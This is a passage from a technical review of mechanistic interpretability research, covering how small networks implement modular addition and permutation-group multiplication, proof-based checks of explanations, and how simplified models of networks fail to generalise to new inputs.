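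In their main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Using only the weights, they also proved an upper bound on this error, but the bound was 48 to 70%. The proof assumes that every rectangle misses the curve by as much as the curve's steepness allows, whereas in the network overestimates partly cancel nearby underestimates.

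The description also fits most retrained networks. Of 151 networks that differed only in their random starting point and training pairs, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 networks contained 358 circles in total, and for 82% of the circles every measured error was below 10%.

The network Yip and colleagues studied has fixed attention and averages its inputs, so its scores should follow the Pizza formula. But the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86%.

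The cause turned out to be a small part of each neuron's input that the single-frequency description leaves out. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the input to the ReLU. The largest of the remaining components usually has exactly twice that frequency, and it adds a term to the scores proportional to

−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c)

The Pizza factor is zero when a and b are opposite, which is where this term helps most, and largest when they are equal, where the term subtracts from it. Together, the factor and the term make the score almost independent of the distance between a and b, as the Clock formula requires. So a component with at most a few percent of the variance corrects the algorithm's main weakness and changes which formula fits the output.

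### One shape or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks carry out a single, more abstract procedure. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number in the range is on both lists.

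Each such list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. Since 113 is prime, no frequency sorts the numbers into exact cosets, but each frequency still forms similar groups. On the circle for k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one less than 113. A neuron at that frequency therefore responds about equally to the correct answer and to the numbers 8 and 16 away. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Every frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the correct answer is near the centre of the active group on all the circles.

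McCracken and colleagues prove that for a modulus of 113, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with 90% probability, for the correct answer to beat every other by more than 0.1 per frequency. For a modulus of a million, thirteen are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network does better than this guarantee, with a lead of about 0.48 per frequency if its five frequencies have equal weight. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus in transformers and in networks with trainable embeddings, but networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings used every available frequency, about half the modulus.

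Their account covers both the Clock and Pizza algorithms because it doesn't specify the details of the computation. It explains why networks need several frequencies and roughly how many. It can't predict which pairs of numbers will be hard for a network to add, since that depends on whether the score shrinks for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim, which is that Clock and Pizza networks have the same geometry. They group all the neurons that share a frequency and look at the inputs to their ReLUs together. Each input is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with one phase for each number. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends only on

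(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

which is twice the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm, so the points fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, a surface shaped like the skin of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Adding its coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group, and the points formed the same disc. In a network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. The pattern held over hundreds of trained networks. They conclude that a pure Clock, in which the first layer already places each pair on a circle according to its sum, is possible in theory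 but does not arise naturally in practice.

The distributions of neuron phases in networks with fixed and trainable attention differ by a small but statistically significant amount. The researchers' automated test for holes also classified the final scores of some networks as discs. In the cases they checked by hand, the scores formed a ring with a small hole that the test had missed.

Networks that share a disc can still differ in other respects. Zhong and colleagues had measured how the scores would respond to small changes in each number's embedding. The responses to the two numbers were 99% similar in their Pizza network but only 33% similar in their Clock network. This difference may be compatible with a shared disc, because the disc describes where the network puts actual pairs of numbers, while the responses describe what would happen if an embedding changed slightly and no longer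 matched any actual number.

### Between the numbers

In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) examined such movements in the modulo-113 network itself, using the version that Nanda and colleagues released. They first confirmed that it gets all 12,769 pairs right.

Their reference is complex multiplication, which adds angles. Multiplying by a fixed complex number rotates and scales the plane, so a very small circle around any point becomes another very small circle. Maps that do this and also keep clockwise loops clockwise are called conformal.

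A map that is smooth near a point acts there as the sum of two parts. One rotates and rescales the plane, and the other reflects it before rotating and rescaling. The size of the Beltrami coefficient is the size of the reflecting part divided by the size of the other part. When this ratio is 0, the map is conformal at that point. When it is 0.5, a small circle becomes an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. Above 1, the reflecting part is larger and the map reverses orientation, so clockwise loops become anticlockwise.

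To measure this, Fuentes and colleagues replaced the embedding of each number with a point on the circle for one frequency. They then moved the first point slightly in every direction in the circle's plane, ran the trained attention heads and neurons, and recorded the cosine and sine of the same frequency at the output. The medians below come from a 16 × 16 grid of angle pairs, and the reversals come from a 128 × 128 grid.

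| Frequency k | Median size of the Beltrami coefficient | Median length-to-width ratio of the ellipses | Grid points with reversed orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.347 | 2.06 | 1.3% |
| 35 | 0.390 | 2.27 | 8.9% |
| 41 | 0.304 | 1.87 | 5.8% |
| 42 | 0.446 | 2.61 | 21.5% |
| 52 | 0.400 | 2.28 | 4.1% |
| Exact multiplication | 0 | 1 | 0% |

So a network that adds perfectly, and whose scores match the rotation formula to within 5% of the variance, contains a map that stretches small circles to about twice their width and in places turns them over. Training brought the map closer to multiplication, with the median over the five frequencies falling from 0.94 to 0.39. In the trained network, planes chosen at random had a typical median of 0.70, although three of the twenty fell within the range of the five real frequencies. The random planes also had less evenly proportioned coordinates,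 which may explain part of the difference.

However, exact multiplication may be the wrong standard. The ideal Pizza algorithm doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its distance from the centre. Moving the midpoint around the centre therefore has twice the effect of moving it outwards, so every small circle becomes an ellipse exactly twice as long as it is wide. This corresponds to a Beltrami coefficient of size 1/3 everywhere except at opposite inputs, where the midpoint is at the centre. The measured medians are much closer to 1/3 than to 0, which is what we would expect if this network also has the disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in other networks.

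The reversals at k = 14 also fit this reading, because they all lie at or right next to pairs of opposite inputs, where the Pizza signal vanishes and small imperfections can dominate. The much larger reversed region at k = 42 does not fit. A sharper test would check whether the ellipse at each grid point is longest at right angles to the line from the centre to the midpoint, as the Pizza algorithm predicts.

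The results varied more when Fuentes and colleagues trained the network six more times and took the five frequencies with the largest embeddings in each run. Of the 30 medians, 22 fell between 0.30 and 0.45, but four were above 0.90. In one run where the network got every pair right, one frequency had a median of 1.75 and reversed orientation at every grid point. Some of these outliers may be circles that the network barely uses. The original network has such a circle at k = 31, with a median of 1.22. It appears in the embeddings but has little influence on the scores.

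Distortion also seems largely unrelated to how well the network performs. Fuentes and colleagues compared the size of the coefficient for each pair with the margin, the lead of the correct answer over its rivals. The rank correlations, which would be 1 or −1 for a perfect relationship, were no larger than 0.026 at any of the five frequencies. They ran this test partway through training, when the network got only 51% of new pairs right, so distortion could still affect the margins of the finished network. However, the timing of the changes also suggests that distortion and performance are largely unrelated. By pass 2,400, between 74.5% and 96.6% of the fall in distortion had occurred at four of the five frequencies (the fifth hardly changed overall), but the five frequencies explained less than 3% of the variance in the scores, compared with 97% by pass 40,000.

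All these coefficients describe inputs that the network never receives, because there are 113 number tokens and nothing between them. Fuentes and colleagues repeated the measurement starting from the embeddings of 40 real pairs and got similar medians, from 0.31 to 0.45, but the small movements still led away from any real token. Two functions can agree at every token and have very different slopes there. For example, x and x + 0.1 sin(100x) are equal whenever x is a multiple of 2π/100, but at those points the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 11.

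The distortion therefore doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues, whose formula concerns actual pairs of numbers. It does rule out the stronger claim that this part of the network is a smooth multiplication of complex numbers. An experimenter who intervenes on the activations by moving an embedding a third of the way from one number towards the next can't assume that the output angle will move by a third of a step, because the formula wasn't tested on such inputs.

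## Group multiplication: two algebraic accounts tested by proof

Addition modulo n is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into one element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The product xy of two of these permutations means doing y first and then x, and it usually differs from yx.

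Several teams have trained small networks to combine any two permutations in S5, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two teams studied the same kind of network and published conflicting accounts of how it works. A third team then tried to turn each account into a proof that the network is accurate.

### Cosets and representations

The six permutations of three objects illustrate the two ideas behind these accounts. Two of them, the identity and the swap of places 2 and 3, leave the object in place 1 where it is. Combining these two always gives one of the same two, so they form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one further permutation gives a coset. If the further permutation is applied last, the cosets group the six permutations by where they move the object in place 1. If it is applied first, the cosets group them by which object they move into place 1. Either way, there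 are three cosets of two permutations each.

A representation replaces permutations with matrices. If the three objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, each permutation x corresponds to a rotation or reflection that maps the triangle onto itself, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(x). Multiplying ρ(x) by ρ(y) gives ρ(xy), so ρ is a representation. ρ is irreducible because no line through the origin stays in place under all six matrices. A simpler representation, called sign, assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

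The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for the three reflections and −1 for the two rotations, so it distinguishes the identity from the other five. For S5, the same construction uses five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions and gives 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects its permutation leaves in place, minus one, so it is 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation.

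### Multiplying matrices or testing cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the network multiplies matrices. On their account, it converts x and y to the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), uses its ReLU neurons to compute ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), and scores each possible answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). This trace is highest when z = xy, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the rotation formula is a special case.

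Chughtai and colleagues' main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The traces of two representations, standard and sign, explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the part of the neurons' activations that matches the standard representation of xy, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that uniform guessing gives. But that part accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons that use the standard representation. Terms that depend on x alone or y alone accounted for 77%, and the remaining 12% fitted none of these. They did not work out how ReLU neurons could carry out the multiplication.

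In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

One neuron in their account tests whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutation y acts first and moves the object to some place j, so x must then move it from j to place 1. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from x, depending on which place x moves to place 1, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from y, depending on j. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the two places are the same. For example, if y moves the object to place 2 and x moves it from there to place 1, the neuron receives 2 from x and −2 from y.

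In 20 of the 25 combinations the sum is not zero, but the ReLU passes on only the 10 positive sums. A second neuron with the opposite signs is active for the other 10. If either neuron is active, xy does not move 5 to 1, and the output weights favour answers that also don't move 5 to 1. Such tests for all 25 pairs of places can identify any permutation. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks.

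Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. If each coset test were a perfect on/off switch, an answer z would lose one point for every object that z and xy move to different places. Its score would be the number of objects they move to the same place, minus five, which differs from the trace in the standard representation only by a constant. A good fit between scores and traces therefore doesn't favor either account. Even so, in 2025 McCracken and colleagues described the coset result as refuting the claim that networks use representations in the same way for every group.

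### Vectors that the permutations rearrange

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had seen part of the same structure. In the standard representation, each matrix ρ(x) permutes the corners just as x permutes the objects. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices permute a ρ-set. They extracted ρ-sets from trained weights, including a tetrahedron for S4, the permutations of four objects, and an icosahedron for A5, the 60 permutations of five objects made of an even number of swaps.

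In a network that fits their account, all the neurons for a representation project its ρ-set onto one shared direction. Let v(1), …, v(5) be the positions of the five corners along that direction. If x moves a to i and y moves j to b, the neuron that tests whether xy moves j to i receives v(a) − v(b). Stander and colleagues' neuron is the case where the positions are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its inputs are constant on cosets because each depends on the position of a single corner. They are also weighted sums of the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y), the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed.

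Wu and colleagues prove that an input with both of these properties must be a reading of a ρ-set along some direction, but neither property alone is enough. For example, the positions of the five corners along any direction add up to zero, because the corners are centred on the origin. The values 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 are also constant on cosets but add up to 5, so the coset account does not explain why trained neurons avoid such values.

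The full circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of corners, or several neurons that together do the work of one. For S5, their combined score for an answer z simplifies, apart from a constant, to

−[the sum over the five places j of max(0, v(g(j)) − v(j))], where g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

The permutation g undoes y, applies z and then undoes x. If z is the correct answer, g is the identity and the score is zero. If the five positions all differ, any other g moves at least one object to a place with a higher v, so the score is negative. With positions 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the closest wrong answers score −2. The correct answer leads by 2 for all 14,400 inputs, because x and y affect the scores only through g.

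The formula does not match the trace, which gives the same score to every answer one swap away from the correct one. In this circuit, swapping the places with positions 4 and −4 lowers the score by 8, while swapping two neighbouring positions lowers it by 2. With these five positions, the trace explains only about 53% of the variance in the circuit's scores. So a network can use the standard representation throughout without scoring answers by that representation's trace.

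The size of the ρ-sets also explains why, across 50 training runs by Chughtai and colleagues, networks learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign representation, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the product, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Later theory supports the unified account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) mathematically constructs solutions for networks with polynomial activations, and these solutions have essentially the same structure. That paper and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also examine how irreducible representations emerge during training.

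### From an explanation to a guarantee

Even an explanation that fits this well could omit something that the answers depend on. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed testing an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Brute force, which means running every input, can always prove a small network's exact accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of a bound that is nearly as high. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the height of the bound and its simplicity by the shortness of the proof, and notes that the two aims conflict.

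Wu and colleagues' version of the method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which it favours the correct answer.
3. Use the weights of both networks to limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin exceeds that limit.

Suppose the idealised network gives the correct answer a lead of 5. If the real network's score for that answer is at most 2 lower, and its score for any wrong answer is at most 2 higher, the correct answer still leads by at least 1. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because a bad explanation only increases the difference in step 3 and lowers the bound. The proof limits how far the two networks can differ, so an idealisation in Norton's sense becomes evidence about the real network.

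Gross and colleagues tried the idea on 151 one-layer transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number that receives the most attention.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
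| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with worst cases combined more crudely | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It works because attention outputs a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful one alone. The shorter proofs also use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

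The last two rows differ only in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but adding the separate worst cases for each part gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of gap by grouping the terms that depend on the same quantity before taking the worst case.

The bounds also reflected how well the explanation fitted each network. The matrix that determines attention has one main component, which is on average about 620 times as large as the next largest. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be higher for networks where this ratio was larger.

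Their biggest obstacle was compounding structureless error. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices, and replacing that product with its main component causes only a small error. But when they simplified each of the four matrices separately and assumed that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

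Simple sums show the same effect. A hundred independent errors of +0.01 or −0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. With 10,000 such errors, the typical total is about 1 and the worst case is 100. If the errors have no pattern, there may be no short argument that they largely cancel, even when they do. Gross and colleagues suspect this often happens in neural networks.

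### The test on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, with an average accuracy of 100%. Checking a network by brute force took 2.20 seconds on average, while the ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof is faster because the idealised network has the same margin on every input, so one run finds it. These times exclude the work of finding the explanation, which includes labelling each neuron with its representation and vectors.

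The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but most were near either 100% or 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two kinds of deviation from the explanation.

In some networks, the direction along which neurons read the ρ-set varied between neurons, so the argument for an equal margin on all inputs did not apply. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neurons. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as modular-addition networks approximate an integral.

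Fifty-five of the networks had neither deviation, and their average bound was 91.7%. Since the overall average was 50.4%, the 45 deviating networks must have averaged almost exactly zero. The proof therefore failed on essentially every network with a known deviation, although about ten networks without one also fell short of 95%. Deviations were more common for the groups S4 (48% of networks) and A5 (78%), where a complete circuit for the icosahedron needs 144 neurons.

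In the S5 networks without deviations, replacing the weights with the idealised ones reduced the loss, so the part of the weights left unexplained had been making these networks slightly worse. The same was true of Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network. But Wu and colleagues could not prove a meaningful upper bound on the loss, so their guarantee covers which answer gets the highest score, not how much probability the network assigns to it.

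### What a failed bound means

The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks. But in the networks where the ρ-set proof succeeded, the neurons' inputs are close to values that are exactly constant on cosets, so the 0% cannot mean that the neurons don't follow cosets.

The coset account is part of the problem because it specifies too little about the network. It requires a neuron's inputs to cancel whenever xy passes the test, but the inputs might also nearly cancel for many permutations that fail it. It puts few constraints on the output weights and omits the bias, a constant that the network adds to each score. A network could fit the description and still perform badly, so any proof has to add information from the weights or assume the worst case for whatever the account leaves unspecified.

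The proof may also be too loose. In the coset proof, the idealised network favours the correct answer, but by a margin much smaller than the bound on its distance from the real network. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and no formal procedure exists for turning an informal explanation into a proof. Gross and colleagues raised a bound from 35% to 70% without changing the networks, and Yip and colleagues proved a bound on the error in modular addition that was many times the error they measured.

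Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a failed bound as only weak evidence against it. That seems right when the failed bound is the only evidence, but this network is small enough that one can find out why the bound failed by running the real and idealised networks on every input. If their scores nearly always agree, the proof is too loose. If the idealised network makes mistakes that the real one doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

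Interventions have the opposite weakness, because a wrong explanation can pass them. Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They counted this as evidence for the coset account because the matrix multiplication account gives no reason to expect it. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account can't apply there, because a group with a prime number of elements has only itself and the identity as subgroups. The loss still fell, from 0.071 to 0.0045. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and in a ρ-set circuit the t/2 terms cancel across neurons, so using |t| only doubles the scores. Doubling the scores reduces the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

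Running every input is impossible for larger models, and researchers have so far had to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck and proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared dictionary of features. That would make proofs easier to write, but the worst-case errors could still compound. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of bounding the worst case, which might avoid the compounding but would not give a strict guarantee.

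## Bracket matching: simplified models that fail on new inputs

A network that adds numbers or combines permutations has a finite list of possible inputs, so researchers can check a description of the network on all of them. Text has no such list, so researchers fit a description of a language model on some inputs and then rely on it for others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this practice on transformers trained on data they controlled. The simplified versions they built of each network consistently matched the original better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones.

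### Finding the bracket to close

One of their tasks uses Dyck languages, which are sets of strings containing several types of bracket. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. After `( [ ] { < >`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`.

A transformer can solve this by tracking depth, the number of brackets currently open. In the example, the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is `{`. The `[` was also at depth 2 but came earlier, and the more recent `<` was at depth 3.

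An attention head can do this lookup. It computes a query, which is a list of numbers, at the current token and a key, another such list, at each token so far. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest inner products with the query, and copies information from them. If the queries and keys encode depth and position, the head can find the right bracket and copy its type.

The same rule works at any depth, which makes the task a good test of generalisation. Researchers can leave deeply nested strings or certain structures out of the training data. A structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their type, so `([])` and `{()}` share a structure, while `()[]` has a different one. Friedman and colleagues tested their networks on new structures and on deeper nesting. They also used a code-completion task, in which a network predicts how a computer program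 continues. Code contains nested brackets, but it also contains names, keywords and layout, so no short rule gives the right continuation.

### What the simplification throws away

Friedman and colleagues simplified the trained networks' internal states in two main ways. In one, they applied singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, and kept only the leading directions. In the other, they sorted the states into clusters and replaced each state with the centre of its nearest cluster. They then ran the network with the simplified states and compared its predictions with the original's. The simplified network is an idealisation in Norton's sense, and it's faithful if it reproduces the original's predictions, including the wrong ones.

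Clustering can fail on strings deeper than those used to fit the clusters. Suppose the original network handles any depth, but the researchers fit the clusters on strings no deeper than 3. The clusters then stand for depths 1, 2 and 3, and any deeper state goes to the nearest centre, the one for depth 3. After `( [ { ( [ ]`, the current depth is 4 and the correct closing bracket is `)`. The simplified network treats depths 3, 4 and 5 as the same, so it picks the most recent opening bracket at any of them. That is the second `[`, which has already been closed, so the network wrongly predicts `]`. It would not make this kind of mistake on the strings used for fitting.

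Keeping only the leading directions can cause a similar failure. Suppose a state has two uncorrelated coordinates. The first varies across all inputs, with a variance of 1. The second is 1 on deeply nested inputs and 0 elsewhere, and the network needs it to get those inputs right. If 1% of the familiar inputs are deeply nested, the second coordinate has a variance of only 0.0099. Dropping it keeps 99% of the variance and changes at most 1% of the answers. But on a test set where half the inputs are deeply nested, dropping it could change half the answers. If the familiar inputs included no deep nesting, the second coordinate would have no variance, and SVD could discard it with no measurable effect on those inputs.

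### Simplified networks that do better than the original

Friedman and colleagues also found cases where the original network failed on new inputs and the simplified one did better. Simplification can remove errors as well as information. For example, if a network's internal estimate of depth drifts from 3 to 3.4 over a long string, replacing the state with the centre for depth 3 would correct the drift. In a milder case, replacing the modular-addition network's scores with the rotation formula slightly reduced its loss.

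This mismatch is easy to mistake for success, because someone who studied only the simplified network would conclude that the original handles inputs it gets wrong. That could be worse than underestimating the original.

A simplified model can also differ from the network on familiar inputs. *Circuits* are subsets of a network's components or connections that researchers run without the rest. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extracts them from ResNet-101, an image classifier. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, the circuits were 95% accurate at their best size, while the complete network was 78% accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 17% of the photographs. The method also checks whether circuits stay accurate on shifted images, but a circuit can do so without behaving like the network.

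### Why useful features can have little variance

As the circle with a small third coordinate showed, a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network gets both right on new inputs, and its last layer reads both from the same activations in the same way. Yet the linear property accounts for over 50% of the variance in those activations and the nonlinear one for about 5%. In a plot of the leading principal components, the points cluster clearly by the linear property, while the nonlinear one has no visible influence.

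Simple features take up more of the variance partly because networks tend to learn them first. Training on the hard property before the easy one narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways, and mixing them spreads the property's variance over more dimensions.

Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases towards features common in the data. Some bias of this kind would exist even if a network represented rare and common features equally strongly. The coordinate for deep nesting had a variance of only 0.0099, but its variance would have been 0.25 if half the inputs had been deeply nested. So a method that ranks directions by variance tends to discard features needed only on rare inputs.

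### The same gap in a 70-billion-parameter model

Results on small transformers prove that a simplified model can stop matching the original network on new inputs, but they don't establish how common this is in large language models. Large models train on far more varied text, so fewer inputs are new to them. Researchers also rarely know exactly what a large model's training data contained, which makes it hard to choose test inputs that were not in it.

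Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a similar gap in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with options labeled A to D. Some attention heads, which they called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer and make the model more likely to output that letter.

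For each of these heads, the researchers collected the keys at the four labels and the query at the end of the prompt across 1,024 prompts. They subtracted the averages and kept only the three leading directions from SVD. These captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variance, but attention computed from them alone worked as well as the original. The keys in one typical head formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. This helps explain why three directions were enough, since four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

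The researchers then replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P. The three directions now recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Changing the separators between answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference, so the description survived some changes to the prompt but not others. (With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, so that version couldn't test the simplification.)

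With new labels, the queries and keys still pointed roughly the same way but extended less far along the original directions. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if both shrink by half, the score falls to a quarter. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so when the correct label scores 4 higher than another label, it gets about 55 times as much attention. If that lead falls to 1, the correct label gets only 2.7 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the directions partly encode "Nth item in a list" and partly something specific to A, B, C and D.

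The deeper bracket strings were new to both the network and its simplified version. Chinchilla's training data, however, may well have included lists labelled with random letters, though the sample the researchers used to simplify its attention did not. A description can therefore fail even on kinds of input that the network was trained on.

### Circuits that don't transfer between versions of a task

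More recent work finds that circuits in language models have the same problem. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four simple tasks, one of which is to name the contents of one of the boxes described in the prompt. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks. For each one, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections and tested it on other variants. On their faithfulness score, 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the model with the circuit's components disabled.

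Circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. They transferred in one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. The failures depended on the task, though. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs of variants.

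Pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction still had a median overlap of about 62% of their connections, compared with 70% for pairs that transferred both ways and 5% for randomly chosen circuits of the same size. Two circuits can therefore share most of their connections and still differ in a part that one variant needs.

Fitting on a wider mixture of inputs can hide this problem. Rai and colleagues fitted a single circuit on equal numbers of arithmetic and box prompts, and it scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit fitted on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and most of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in one or both of the circuits fitted on a single task. They take this as evidence that the mixed circuit combined two mechanisms. A description can therefore score well on varied data by combining several mechanisms that the network uses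 on different inputs.

### Smaller gaps in compressed models

Engineers who compress language models report much smaller gaps. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as it generates text, and several methods save memory by keeping only some directions of these vectors. *Loki* (2024) applied PCA to 11 language models on three English datasets and found that the keys consistently lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the attention heads provide. *Eigen Attention* (2024) found that directions fitted on one dataset of web text worked best on that dataset, but the choice of dataset hardly affected performance on other tasks.

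Newer methods give similar results. In *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025), an equal mixture of web text and worked mathematics was enough for various applications in three model families. *RACE* (2026) compared directions fitted on general educational web text with directions fitted on task-specific data. The task-specific data usually gave the best results, but improved performance by at most 5.4%.

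These results are compatible with the failures in Chinchilla. The engineers fitted their directions on broad samples of text, while Lieberum and colleagues used questions in a single format and kept only three directions. The engineers also measured average performance rather than agreement with the original model. If compression makes a model fail some questions it used to get right and answer an equal number of others correctly for the first time, its score stays the same. So broad fitting seems to preserve average performance well, but the compressed model may still behave differently from the original on any particular rare input.

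### Checking whether a description still holds

A description fitted on familiar inputs can still be useful if researchers check whether it holds for each new input. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this idea to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They located the part of the model's activations that carries an important intermediate result on familiar inputs. For each new input, they copied that part into runs on familiar inputs and checked whether the output changed as the description implied. If it did, they predicted that the model's answer to the new input was correct.

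In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". When the researchers switched to names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method scored a correct answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring answers by the model's own confidence did this at most 77% of the time. The method did best on eight of ten such changes to the inputs.

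A linear probe did much worse under the same kind of change, as probes for truth sometimes do. On a task of judging whether a price lies within a given range, the probe, trained to predict correctness from the prompt's last token, scored 95.5% on familiar inputs. When the researchers changed the currency format, it scored 62.7%, while their method scored 85.6%.

The method needs a good description of the model's mechanism. On general-knowledge questions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, it was a slightly worse predictor of correct answers on familiar inputs than the model's own confidence. It also predicts only whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't show what the model is doing when the description stops holding.

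## Belief states of a hidden process as points in a triangle

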